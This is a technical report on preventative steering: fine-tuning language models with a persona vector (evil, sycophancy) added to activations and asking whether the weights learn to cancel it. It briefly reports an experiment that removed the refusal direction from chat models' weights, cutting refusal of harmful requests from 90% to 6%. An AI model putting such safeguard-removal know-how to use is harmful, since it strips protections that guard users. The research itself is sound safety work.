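# Do language models learn to cancel a fixed activation offset applied throughout training?

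## What does it mean to train a model with a fixed offset in its activations?

Training with a fixed activation offset means fine-tuning a language model while adding the same vector to its internal activations at every training step, then removing the vector before anyone uses the model. The best-known example is preventative steering, a method for keeping unwanted character traits, such as flattery or malice, out of a model whose training data contain them. Counterintuitively, the developer uses the vector to push the model towards the unwanted trait during training. The question is whether the weights learn to counteract this push, and how the model behaves without it.

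A language model is a neural network that takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for each text. The offset is added to the activations, and training changes only the weights.

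### The residual stream and steering vectors

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector that starts as the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the input), and every layer adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever enters at one layer is still present at later ones unless one of them adds its negative.

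Because the stream is a sum, a person can also add a vector to it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model separately on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added it to the stream while the model continued some other text. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

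A vector of this kind is called a steering vector, a direction in activation space that changes a model's behaviour when added to the residual stream. The vector is multiplied by a steering coefficient, whose size sets the strength of the push and whose sign sets whether it goes towards the behaviour or away from it. Turner and colleagues compare their vectors to "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a network layer adds regardless of its input. Training normally sets it, but here a person chooses it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists small data needs, low cost and unchanged model parameters among the attractions of steering.

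### How to compute a persona vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced an automated way to extract one using only the trait's name and a plain-language description. The paper's examples include evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), as well as harmless traits such as politeness and optimism.

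Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow the same recipe and give its details. They write a set of questions likely to bring the trait out. The model answers each question twice, once under an instruction such as "You are an evil assistant" and once under a neutral one. (A prompt that asks for the opposite of the trait can take the neutral prompt's place.) A second language model, acting as judge, scores every answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and a pair survives only if the first answer reaches 50 and the other stays below it. The researchers then run the model over the surviving answers and average the activations at each layer, counting only the tokens of the answer itself. The persona vector is the difference of the two averages:

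v = (mean activation on answers that show the trait) − (mean activation on answers that lack it)

Both sets answer the same questions, so the subtraction removes much of what is specific to each question, and what is left should mostly reflect the trait. Each layer has its own vector. A coefficient of 1 adds roughly the average gap between showing the trait and lacking it. The same coefficient can produce pushes of different sizes for different traits, layers and models, because their vectors differ in length.

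### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so worse predictions give a higher loss. Gradient descent computes whether raising or lowering each trainable weight slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights a little in those directions, and repeats this on the next batch of texts.

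Updating every weight of a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original weight matrices and to train a small correction to them. If W₀ is a frozen matrix and x its input, the layer computes

W₀x + BAx

where A and B are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀ but a low rank r. (In practice a constant factor scales the second term.) For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 entries, a correction of rank 64 has 512,000 trainable numbers in place of 16 million. B starts at zero, so the model at the first training step is exactly the original model. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀ once and for all, and the result runs like any other model.

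Grant and colleagues usually use LoRA in their experiments on preventative steering. The original weights and the steering vector stay frozen, so any lasting difference between the original model and the deployed one must be in LoRA's matrices A and B.

### The forward pass in training and at deployment

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to prediction. During training with an offset, the pass contains one extra addition:

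h̃ = h + εv

Here h is the residual stream at the output of one chosen layer, at one token position. The vector v is the steering vector for that layer and has the same dimension as h, and ε is the steering coefficient. During training, the sum h̃ replaces h as the input to all later layers. At deployment, εv is no longer added, so the later layers receive h.

The product εv is the fixed offset. It is the same at every token position, in every text and at every training step, so it carries no information about any particular text. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the words the model has to predict are already written, so the offset doesn't change them. It changes only the internal state from which the model predicts them.

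The value of h depends on the weights, although the notation does not show this. Training changes the layers that produce h, so the same text gives a different h afterwards. Training also changes the later layers, which turn the stream into a prediction. Removing εv after training therefore leaves the trained weights running without the offset that was present throughout training, and does not restore the original model.

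The main experiments of Grant and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 28 layers, and add the offset after the 20th layer with a coefficient of 2. In any single forward pass, the offset doesn't change what the first 20 layers compute. But it does affect the network's output, and therefore the loss that gradient descent uses to update the LoRA matrices in all 28 layers. Three epochs over 4,681 training examples, in batches of 32, make about 440 updates, all with the same offset in place.

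### Preventative steering as a procedure

Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine, because giving the model a dose of "evil" during training is supposed to make it more resilient to evil training data. The stated rationale is that the steering vector already supplies the shift in character needed to fit the data, so the weights don't need to change as much to produce it.

1. Choose the trait to keep out, usually one that the training data display or might teach as a side effect.
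2. Extract the persona vector for that trait from the model, before any fine-tuning.
3. Fine-tune on the data as usual, with εv added to the residual stream on every forward pass and ε positive, so that the push is towards the trait.
4. Remove the vector, and deploy or test the model without it.

The developer has to pick the layer and the coefficient, and neither choice is obvious in advance. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination, and repeat the training at coefficients from 0 to 3. The run at 0 is fine-tuning with the same data and settings but no offset. It is the main comparison for any claim about the offset's effect, because fine-tuning changes a model even without steering.

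A related method, inoculation prompting, uses a prompt instead of the vector used in preventative steering. The developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training examples, and leaves it out at deployment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the instruction in the user's message. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

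### Steering in training, in use, or in both

"Steering" covers several setups that differ in when the vector is present, and it is easy to misapply a conclusion about one to another.

| Arrangement | Residual stream in training | Residual stream in use |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | h | h |
| Steering only at inference | h | h + εv |
| Steering only in training | h + εv | h |
| Steering in both | h + εv | h + εv |

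Steering only at inference, when a finished model is run to produce text, is the older practice. To suppress a trait, the developer makes ε negative, which subtracts the vector. Anthropic does this to models after fine-tuning, to undo a trait they have picked up. Tang and colleagues do it to the original model, without fine-tuning. In both cases gradient descent never runs with the vector present, so the weights have not adapted to it, and removing the vector restores the earlier model exactly.

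This report is about steering only in training, the only arrangement in which the weights adapt to an offset that is then removed. The signs are easy to confuse because someone who wants less sycophancy would subtract the sycophancy vector if steering at inference but add it if steering in training.

When the steering vector is present in both training and use, the model runs under the same condition it trained in. If the weights have adapted to the offset, someone who saw only the model's answers might notice nothing odd, because the adaptation and the offset are both present. This arrangement is mostly useful for measurement. For instance, Grant and colleagues record their trained models' activations without the vector and then with it restored.

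### Unwanted and wanted traits

Preventative steering pushes the model towards a trait the developer does not want. If the weights come to counteract the offset, this helps the developer, at least on that trait, because the model should show less of it once the offset is removed.

A developer can also add a vector for a trait they want. Suppose a company wants a more polite model, so it adds a politeness vector throughout fine-tuning and expects some of the politeness to remain after the vector is removed. If the weights counteract the offset, the model will end up less polite than plain fine-tuning would have made it. The mathematics is the same whether or not the developer wants the trait. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this risk, warning that the methods they study could suppress desirable traits. Using a negative coefficient on an unwanted trait raises the same worry, since steering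 away from evil during training is, in effect, an offset towards a wanted trait.

Steering during training is sometimes meant to make a behaviour last rather than to keep a trait out of the model. *VSPO* (2026), short for vector-steered policy optimization, uses it this way in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Steering in VSPO varies the outputs that the model learns from, whereas in supervised fine-tuning with a fixed offset, the training texts are the same with or without the vector. A behaviour that lasts after VSPO is therefore weak evidence about the effects of training with a fixed offset.

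### One concrete case

A chat model may sometimes agree with users who are wrong. For example, when a user writes that the greatest common divisor of 36 and 60 is 6, the model sometimes confirms this, although the right answer is 12. Wichers and colleagues measure sycophancy with this kind of test, as the rate at which a model confirms a user's incorrect solution. If a developer fine-tunes the model with the sycophancy vector added at every token and every training step, then removes the vector, repeating the test shows whether the model is as sycophantic as it was before fine-tuning.

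Once the offset is removed, the model may be as sycophantic as it was before training. It may be more sycophantic, if training has written some of the trait into the weights. It may also be less sycophantic, which is called overshoot because the model has moved past its original behaviour in the direction opposite to the offset's push. Even if the sycophancy score is unchanged, something else may have changed, such as how readily the model refuses dangerous requests or how it would behave if the offset were added again.

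"Less sycophantic" can mean less than the original model or less than a model fine-tuned on the same data without the offset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model confirms 20 wrong answers in 100, that plain fine-tuning on flattering data raises this to 90, and that fine-tuning on the same data with the offset gives 40 once the offset is removed. The drop from 90 to 40 would be evidence of compensation, a weight change that the offset causes and that counteracts its effect during training. It would not be overshoot, because 40 is still above the original 20. A score of 5 would be evidence of compensation and also count as overshoot, because it is below both 90 and 20.

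The two baselines are nearly equal if the developer trains the model on self-generated data (responses sampled from the model itself). Fine-tuning on such data without an offset should barely change the model, so the score should stay near 20. A clear departure from 20 in the steered run would then have to come from the offset.

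## Why would gradient descent cancel the offset?

Gradient descent computes the loss with the offset in place and has no information that the offset is temporary. If the offset makes the model's predictions worse, any weight change that counteracts it will lower the loss. The extent of this effect is easiest to see in a simplified model with one trainable vector at the point where the offset enters.

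### An offset is a different starting point

The likeness between a steering vector and a bias is exact, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*. A layer that computes Wx + b computes Wx + b + εv when steered, and the rest of the network would receive exactly the same numbers if the bias itself were larger by εv. Suppose that b is trainable, and write c for the total:

c = b + εv

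The loss depends on b only through c, so its gradients with respect to b and c are equal. Every training step therefore changes b and c by the same amount.

Two runs use the same data in the same order. The steered run has the offset and a bias that starts at b₀, while the unsteered run has no offset and a bias that starts at b₀ + εv. On the first batch, both networks compute the same activations, get the same gradients for all their weights and make the same update, so the same is true on every later batch. At the end of training, the unsteered run's bias equals c, the sum of the steered run's bias and the offset, and all the other weights match. The developer then removes the offset from the steered run, which leaves a bias of c − εv.

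Training with a fixed offset is thus equivalent to adding the trait offset εv to the model's bias b, fine-tuning as usual, and subtracting εv afterwards. This holds for any network and any loss, even if training doesn't converge, but it requires an optimiser whose updates depend only on the gradients. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little towards zero at each step, breaks the equivalence slightly because it acts on b in one run and on b + εv in the other.

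### The deployed model moves by s − ε

Going from this equivalence to a prediction takes one more assumption. Suppose that plain fine-tuning would move the bias by sv, so that s is the shift along v that the data call for, in the same units as ε. Suppose also that training ends in the same place whether the bias starts at b₀ or at b₀ + εv. Then c ends at b₀ + sv in the steered run. Removing the offset leaves b₀ + (s − ε)v, so the deployed model has moved along v by

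s − ε

For an unwanted trait that the data would teach, s is positive, and the outcome depends on how the coefficient compares with it:

- If ε is smaller than s, the deployed model keeps part of the trait, though less than plain fine-tuning would have given it.
- If ε equals s, the offset supplies the whole shift. The bias has no reason to move, and the deployed model stays where it started.
- If ε is larger than s, the bias has to move backwards to fit the data. The deployed model overshoots.

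The usual rationale for preventative steering, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives, covers the range up to ε = s, where the vector supplies some or all of the shift. The equation also applies when ε is larger than s, where the same mechanism causes overshoot. A developer who finds that a small coefficient prevents a trait should therefore expect a larger one to push the trait below its original level.

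Neutral data favor no shift along v, so s is 0 and the deployed model moves by −ε, the full offset in reverse. In the equivalent run, fine-tuning removes the trait from the bias because the data don't support it, and the developer then subtracts the trait a second time. The LessWrong post *follow up experiments on preventative steering* reports that sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from above zero to about zero after training with the offset on benign medical data or on self-generated data. The scores moved in the predicted direction, but they can't go below zero, so they can't show whether the shift reached its full size.

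In the same case, steering towards a wanted trait during training leaves the deployed model with less of that trait than plain fine-tuning would. Suppose we train with a politeness vector at ε = 1. If the data are no more polite than the model already is, the deployed model ends up one unit less polite than the original. If fitting the data requires a politeness shift of s = 3, the deployed model gains two units instead of the three it would gain from plain fine-tuning.

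In all of these cases, plain fine-tuning ends at s and steered training ends at s − ε, so the difference is always ε. The compensation coefficient, the fraction of the offset that the trained weights cancel, is therefore 1 even when nothing overshoots. Whether the deployed model also ends up below the original depends on s, which depends on both the data and the model.

Adding the vector back at inference should also remove any difference between steered and plain training, because the total returns to b₀ + sv, where plain fine-tuning ends. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*. Their vector points from the activations on the model's own answers to those on the reference answers in the training data, so fitting the data presumably does require a shift along it. They added half of the average vector at every answer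 token during training and nothing at test time. Accuracy was higher than after plain fine-tuning in 10 of 12 pairings of a Qwen model with a dataset. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.1%, compared with 76.9% after plain fine-tuning.

These gains don't contradict the formula, which concerns position along v, not accuracy, though removing a vector that points towards the correct answers might be expected to lower accuracy. A smaller shift towards the reference answers may even improve accuracy if much of that shift is stylistic. When Chen and colleagues added the vector back at inference, the gain went away, as the formula predicts. This is weak support, because adding the vector didn't help any of the three checkpoints they tried, and it may damage any model it is added to.

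### A worked example with one number

Let the bias be a single number b that starts at 0, and let the loss be

L = ½(b + ε − 2)²

The total that best fits the data is 2, so s = 2. The derivative of the loss with respect to b is b + ε − 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step subtracts a tenth of that derivative from b.

Take ε = 3. At the first step the total is 3, which is 1 too high, so b moves from 0 to −0.1. The total is now 2.9, the error is 0.9, and b moves to −0.19. The next step takes it to −0.271. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, and b approaches −1. In general, after T steps,

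b = (2 − ε)(1 − 0.9ᵀ)

After 10 steps the second factor is 0.65, so training is 65% of the way to convergence. The table shows b at deployment, when the offset has been removed. It also covers neutral data, where the target is 0 instead of 2.

| ε | Target 2, after 10 steps | Target 2, at convergence | Target 0, after 10 steps | Target 0, at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.95 | 3 | 0.65 | 1 |
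| 0 | 1.30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1 | −0.65 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.30 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1 | −1.95 | −3 |

The ε = 0 row shows plain fine-tuning. Steering away from the trait during training (ε = −1) leaves the model with more of the trait than plain fine-tuning does (3 instead of 2), because the bias has to make up for the subtraction as well as fit the data.

Stopping early leaves every number closer to zero but changes no signs. With ε = 3, b is already negative after one step, so it can overshoot before training converges. After 10 steps, the compensation coefficient is 0.65 at any non-zero ε. For ε = 3, plain training gives b = 1.30 and steered training gives b = −0.65. The difference of 1.95 is 65% of the offset.

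### When training starts to push back

The loss of a real model is not a parabola, but the point at which training turns against the offset has a general description. The vector enters at every token position t, so a small increase in ε moves the residual stream at every position along v. The chain rule then gives an identity that Grant and colleagues use to connect the loss with the gradient:

dL/dε = Σₜ ⟨∇L(hₜ), v⟩

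Here ∇L(hₜ) is the activation gradient, the direction in which changing the stream at position t raises the loss fastest. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how much the gradient points along v. We can find the left side without training by running the model on the data at several coefficients and measuring the loss at each.

A trainable bias also enters at every position, so the gradient on b is the sum of the same activation gradients. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the projection of b on v by −η · dL/dε. The bias therefore moves towards the trait while a larger ε would still lower the loss (negative slope), and away from it once ε is past the value with the lowest loss (positive slope). In the worked example, the slope at the start is ε − 2, which changes sign at ε = 2. In Grant and colleagues' main experiment, the untrained model's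 loss is lowest near ε = 0.75, well below the coefficient of 2 they train with.

The identity gives the direction of the first push on a bias. It doesn't give the end point, because the minimum can move as the other weights change. And for weights other than a bias, the push on the activations and their actual movement can differ. Grant and colleagues derive the change in the stream at position t after one small step as

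Δhₜ ≈ −η Σₜ′ Jₜ Jₜ′ᵀ ∇L(hₜ′)

where Jₜ contains the derivatives of hₜ with respect to the weights, and the sum runs over all positions t′ in the text. For a bias, Jₜ is the identity matrix, so all positions count equally and all move together. For the matrices inside a transformer, the products JₜJₜ′ᵀ can turn or shrink the push, and the gradient at one position also moves the activations at others. A gradient that points away from the trait makes a movement away from it likely, without guaranteeing it. The one-step test by Grant and colleagues came out as expected at the steered layer, where the update computed with the offset turned the activations away from the evil vector on all 100 sequences, compared with the update computed without it.

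### Why a constant error is learned early

Fine-tuning is short, often a few hundred updates, so the speed of cancellation matters. It helps that the offset is the same at every token, because the gradient on the bias is a sum over tokens. Suppose the offset causes the same error at every token, and each token also has an independent error of similar size. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, the shared error adds up to 10,000 times its size at one token, while the independent errors partly cancel and add up to only about 100 times the size of one (the square root of 10,000). Real errors are neither independent nor equal in size, but the imbalance is large.

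Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) study a closely related effect in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. The optimal constant solution is the best answer a network can give while ignoring its input, which for a squared error is the average of the targets. They prove that deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them, learn this solution first if they have biases and the data meet a symmetry condition. Such networks learn each component of the full solution faster the stronger it is in the correlations between inputs and outputs, and the constant component is the strongest. The effect is present even when the bias starts at zero, because the speedup comes from the network's ability to change the bias.

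Rubruck and colleagues found the same early phase in image-recognition networks without biases, as long as the images of different classes resembled one another. The phase disappeared when they moved each class of handwritten digit to its own part of a larger image, so that the classes had nothing in common. A component shared by all inputs can therefore have the same effect as a bias, which matters for transformers that have none. However, these networks were all trained from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from a network that already works.

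*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 language models before and after fine-tuning on narrow material, such as documents full of invented facts about baking. The average difference in activations revealed the fine-tuning topic even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding that difference to the residual stream made a model write text much like its fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning had in effect taught the models a constant vector.

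Their explanation is that all the training texts share something, so a model can lower its loss by encoding it all the time. To test this in three models, they reset the activations along the learned difference to the original model's values. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three, which suggests the constant vector had been helping there, and lowered the loss on unrelated text in two. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the vector considerably, even at one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts.

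The constant error from a fixed offset is harder to remove, because the training code adds the offset to neutral text too. Mixing in neutral text would reduce s but leave ε unchanged, so by the s − ε argument, the deployed model would move further in the opposite direction.

### Where the simple model may fail

The formula describes one direction, but a trait may not be confined to it. If the bias can move in every direction and both runs converge to the same total, their learned biases still differ by exactly εv, whatever else the model learns from the data. However, the model's position along v isn't enough to predict its behaviour. In the main experiment of Grant and colleagues, a loss minimum near 0.75 and a coefficient of 2 imply an overshoot, yet the deployed model scores 33 out of 100 for evil, while the original scores close to zero. Plain fine-tuning gives 92, so the offset prevented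 much of the trait, but the model evidently learned some of it by a route that the offset didn't cover. A model can therefore show more of the trait than before even when s − ε is negative.

The parabola is also an idealisation, since it implies that training can settle however large the coefficient is. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly models prefer text that expresses a concept as they increased the coefficient of its vector at inference. The preference (in log-odds) rose roughly linearly only for small coefficients, then levelled off, while the model's ability to produce a valid answer peaked near a coefficient of zero and declined on both sides. At large coefficients the offset damages the computation, so the loss must depend on more than the shift along v. Grant and colleagues trained with coefficients from 100 to 5,000 and got models that produced only incoherent text. A real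 loss can also have several minima, so the runs starting at b₀ and at b₀ + εv may settle in different ones. In that case, the steered run would still be equivalent to the run from the shifted start, but the result s − ε would no longer hold.

How close training gets to convergence depends partly on how strongly the direction affects the loss. If κ is the curvature of the loss along v (1 in the worked example), training completes a fraction 1 − (1 − ηκ)ᵀ of the shift in T steps. A direction that hardly affects the predictions has a small κ, so training may end before completing much of the shift. In Grant and colleagues' run at ε = 2, the activations' projection on the evil vector stopped changing in the second half of training, which suggests that the run reached a balance. But their learning rate also fell steadily to zero, which would slow any movement.

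The free bias is the least realistic assumption. Many transformers have no bias at the point where the offset enters, and standard LoRA leaves biases frozen, so any cancellation has to come from the matrices. It may also happen elsewhere in the network. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed or weakened the refusal direction in the weights of five chat models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary instruction data, of which about 0.1% were refusals. The refusal rate rose back to 61%, but training had reversed only about 0.4% of the edit on average.

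The edit by Glass and colleagues differs from a fixed offset because it suppresses a direction instead of adding a constant, and it stays in the model permanently. Still, their result shows that gradient descent can restore a behaviour without undoing the intervention at its source. If the same is true of offsets, a model could compensate fully with very little −εv at the injection layer. They also edited the models to give shorter answers, which few training examples contradicted. About 73% of that effect survived the same kind of fine-tuning, with large differences between models. This fits the view that the pressure to cancel an intervention comes from the loss on the data, and that an intervention can persist if the data don't contradict it.

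### The training loss does not settle the offset-free case

Even if all these assumptions held approximately, the training loss would still contain no term for the model's behavior without the offset, so two sets of weights could have the same training loss but behave differently at deployment.

A variation on the worked example makes this concrete. Take neutral data with target 0 and ε = 2, and let the network also have a gain w, which sets how strongly later layers respond to the offset. The loss becomes

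L = ½(b + 2w)²

with b starting at 0 and w at 1. Without the offset, the output is just b. At least three solutions bring the training loss to zero:

- The bias moves to −2 and the gain stays at 1. This is subtraction, and the deployed output is −2.
- The gain falls to 0 and the bias stays at 0. The network has become insensitive to the offset, and the deployed output is 0.
- A more flexible network produces −2 only when it detects the offset. This is gating, and the deployed output is again 0.

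Gradient descent on b and w together reaches another solution, b = −0.4 and w = 0.2. The gradient on w is always twice the gradient on b, so w moves twice as far. The deployed model overshoots by 0.4, a fifth of what the free-bias model predicts. The free-bias model gave the full −2 only because gradient descent could change nothing but the bias.

Which of these solutions training reaches depends on the starting weights, which weights are trainable, the optimiser's path, and the data. In the example, only the offset passes through the gain, so lowering w does not increase the loss. In a language model, the residual stream also varies along v from token to token, and if that variation helps prediction, the network would lose accuracy by ceasing to respond to v. The same variation may make the problem milder when the offset is small compared with the natural spread of h along v, because many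 offset-free activations then fall within the range that the later layers received in training. With a larger offset, fewer do.

No source appears to test this underdetermination directly. The nearest evidence comes from Grant and colleagues, who measured the gradient along the evil vector throughout a steered training run, both with the vector in the forward pass and with it removed. As training went on, the push away from the trait faded with the vector present, while the gradient without it would have pushed the same weights increasingly towards the trait. Along that direction, the weights therefore fit the training data less and less well without the vector, which is how the model would later run. The training loss does not reflect this because it is always computed with the vector present.

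## Can a transformer absorb a constant vector into its weights?

Real language models mostly lack the trainable bias that the simple model relied on. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write the MLP of most modern models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, as

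MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The formula has three matrices and no added constant. Qwen2.5 models do have some biases in their attention parts, but standard LoRA doesn't train them. The matrices can still supply a close approximation to a constant shift, because the activations they multiply have an average that isn't zero.

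### How a matrix adds a nearly constant vector

A layer can absorb a constant vector into its bias, but not exactly into its weight matrix alone. Xu and colleagues assume a layer that has a bias, and treat a steering vector as a change to that bias. This is consistent with Glass and colleagues' statement that a constant offset, unlike the projections in their own experiments, cannot be absorbed into weights. They mean weight matrices alone, and want an edit that matches steering exactly on every input. No matrix can match a constant offset this way, because multiplying the zero vector by a matrix gives zero, while adding the offset gives εv.

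Fine-tuning has an easier job, because it only needs to counteract the offset on activations that actual texts produce. Consider LoRA at rank 1, where B is a single column b (not a bias) and A is a single row aᵀ:

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (aᵀx)b

The product aᵀx is one number, so the update always adds a multiple of b, and the size of that multiple depends on the input. If aᵀx is close to some value m at every token, the update adds nearly the same vector each time, and choosing b = −εv/m approximately cancels the offset.

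How constant can aᵀx be? Split each activation into the average μ and a remainder r that differs from token to token. Choosing a = μ/|μ|² gives

aᵀx = 1 + μᵀr/|μ|²

which averages exactly 1. The error is small if activations vary little along μ compared with the length of μ. Training can also pick an a that avoids the directions in which activations vary most. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the lowest variance that aᵀx can have while averaging 1 is 1/(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). A large average also keeps the weight change small, since with a = μ/|μ|² its size is ε|v|/|μ|.

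*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations, which is near zero if they have no common direction. This average was clearly positive in the residual stream of GPT-2 models at every layer, but much lower in Llama-2. A low value may still be enough. If the average cosine is only 0.05, all activations are equally long, and their variation is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, then aᵀx varies by about 7% around its average. This is a rough estimate, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

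More recently, Cao, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen3-0.6B model from scratch for *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026). Late in training, almost every token's activation at the input to the deepest MLP had a positive cosine similarity with the average activation. The average had also grown relative to the typical activation, most in the early and middle layers.

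### The gradient contains a bias term

A suitable update could exist without gradient descent finding it. Cao and colleagues split the gradient for a weight matrix into two parts. In the notation used here, with d for the gradient at the layer's output and n for the number of tokens,

dL/dW = (part from deviations around the averages) + n · d̄μᵀ

where d̄ is the average of d over tokens. If the layer had a bias, the gradient on it would be n · d̄. The second part is thus the bias gradient written into a matrix, with the average activation taking the place of a constant input. A step along this part moves the layer's average output |μ|² times as far as the same step on a real bias would. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B, and the average reaches it through the random matrix A. That blurs the average without removing it.

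Cao and colleagues did not use steering in their experiments, and they found a weaker common component in the output gradients than in the activations. A fixed offset causes a constant error, which should strengthen the common component in the gradients.

Transformers also learn to produce constants during ordinary training. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), attention concentrates on a few tokens with extremely large activations. Their contribution is nearly identical at all positions and similar across inputs, so they act as a bias that the architecture doesn't provide. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the large activations disappeared when researchers trained a GPT-2 model with explicit biases in its attention. A fine-tuned model could presumably produce a new constant by changing what these tokens contribute.

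### LoRA can learn a nearly fixed direction

The most direct evidence that LoRA does this in practice comes from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where the training data imply a lesson but never state it. In one task, they trained the model to always choose the risky option (or always the safe one), then tested whether it would describe itself as risky or safe. The LoRA adapter had rank 64 and, in the main analysis, changed one matrix in one layer.

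Wang and colleagues then recorded the vector that LoRA added at 40 token positions, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosine between any two of these vectors was almost always close to 1 in absolute value. The update could use up to 64 directions but mostly used one. Extracting that direction and adding it as a steering vector reproduced much of the effect on a task about identifying functions, although the results varied more and generalised less well than LoRA's.

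Two vectors can have an absolute cosine near 1 but differ in sign or length, and cancelling an offset requires both to match. The training data also covered only one concept, which favours a single direction. So the experiment shows that LoRA readily learns to write along one line, but it is weaker evidence that LoRA writes a constant amount.

*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) offers a way to check how closely a trained LoRA update acts like a constant vector. The method scales the update by a factor s, computes how each activation changes as s rises from zero, and averages these changes over a dataset. The average is the constant vector that best fits the changes. The mean squared error of this fit is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two activations in the dataset and Q is an upper bound on how quickly the change varies with the activation. For the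 rank-one update, the error is |b|² times the variance of aᵀx, which can be far below this bound.

### How much can constant vectors achieve?

There is little reason to expect training to produce constant shifts unless they help lower the loss. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models and trained only one vector per layer, using reinforcement learning on maths problems. They compared this with reinforcement learning on all the weights and with LoRA at rank 4. The table gives accuracy in percent after training and testing on GSM8K.

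| Model | Before training | All weights | Vectors only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |

Across all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the vectors ended between 6.9 points below full training and 7.9 points above it. Some of the gain probably comes from format, because the reward required the answer to be inside a particular marker, and two of the models score near zero before training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly simple effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where starting each answer with the word "To" gave about 75% of the improvement from a vector trained at the last layer. Such gains are less impressive as reasoning, but they are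 relevant here because a constant shift only needs to change general tendencies to be worth learning.

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, ran a larger test on diffusion transformers, which generate images and videos by removing noise in steps. For eight models that others had improved by reinforcement learning, they fitted constant vectors to make the original model's predictions match those of the improved one. The vectors were the same for every prompt and token but differed between layers and between early and late steps. The vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the gain in reward on the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on the two video models. On one image model, the vectors had 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million for LoRA. When the researchers instead trained only the vectors by reinforcement learning,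 starting from zero, the gains slightly exceeded the original ones (103.6% and 104.6%).

These results show that constant vectors are sufficient, but the weight updates themselves may have worked differently. Averaging the activation changes that reinforcement learning had caused recovered only 12–79% of the gain. The vectors also did less well with supervised fine-tuning, which preventative steering uses. For image models that had learned to draw new people, they recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, less than a LoRA of the same size. Unlike cancelling an offset, however, drawing a new face requires new information.

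Adila and colleagues got closer to full fine-tuning in language models by using supervised training to learn one vector per layer. Averaged over six benchmarks, this method came within 1.7 to 4.7 points of full fine-tuning in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### Weights and steering learn the same directions

Adila and colleagues also examined what happens when weights and steering interventions are trained together. They first compared changing the MLP's input with changing its weights. To first order, the two have the same form, except that changing W_d adds a term that steering after the MLP can account for but steering at the input can't. The equivalence holds only for small changes.

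Their simplified model of a layer is

y(x) = x + (W + δW)F(x)

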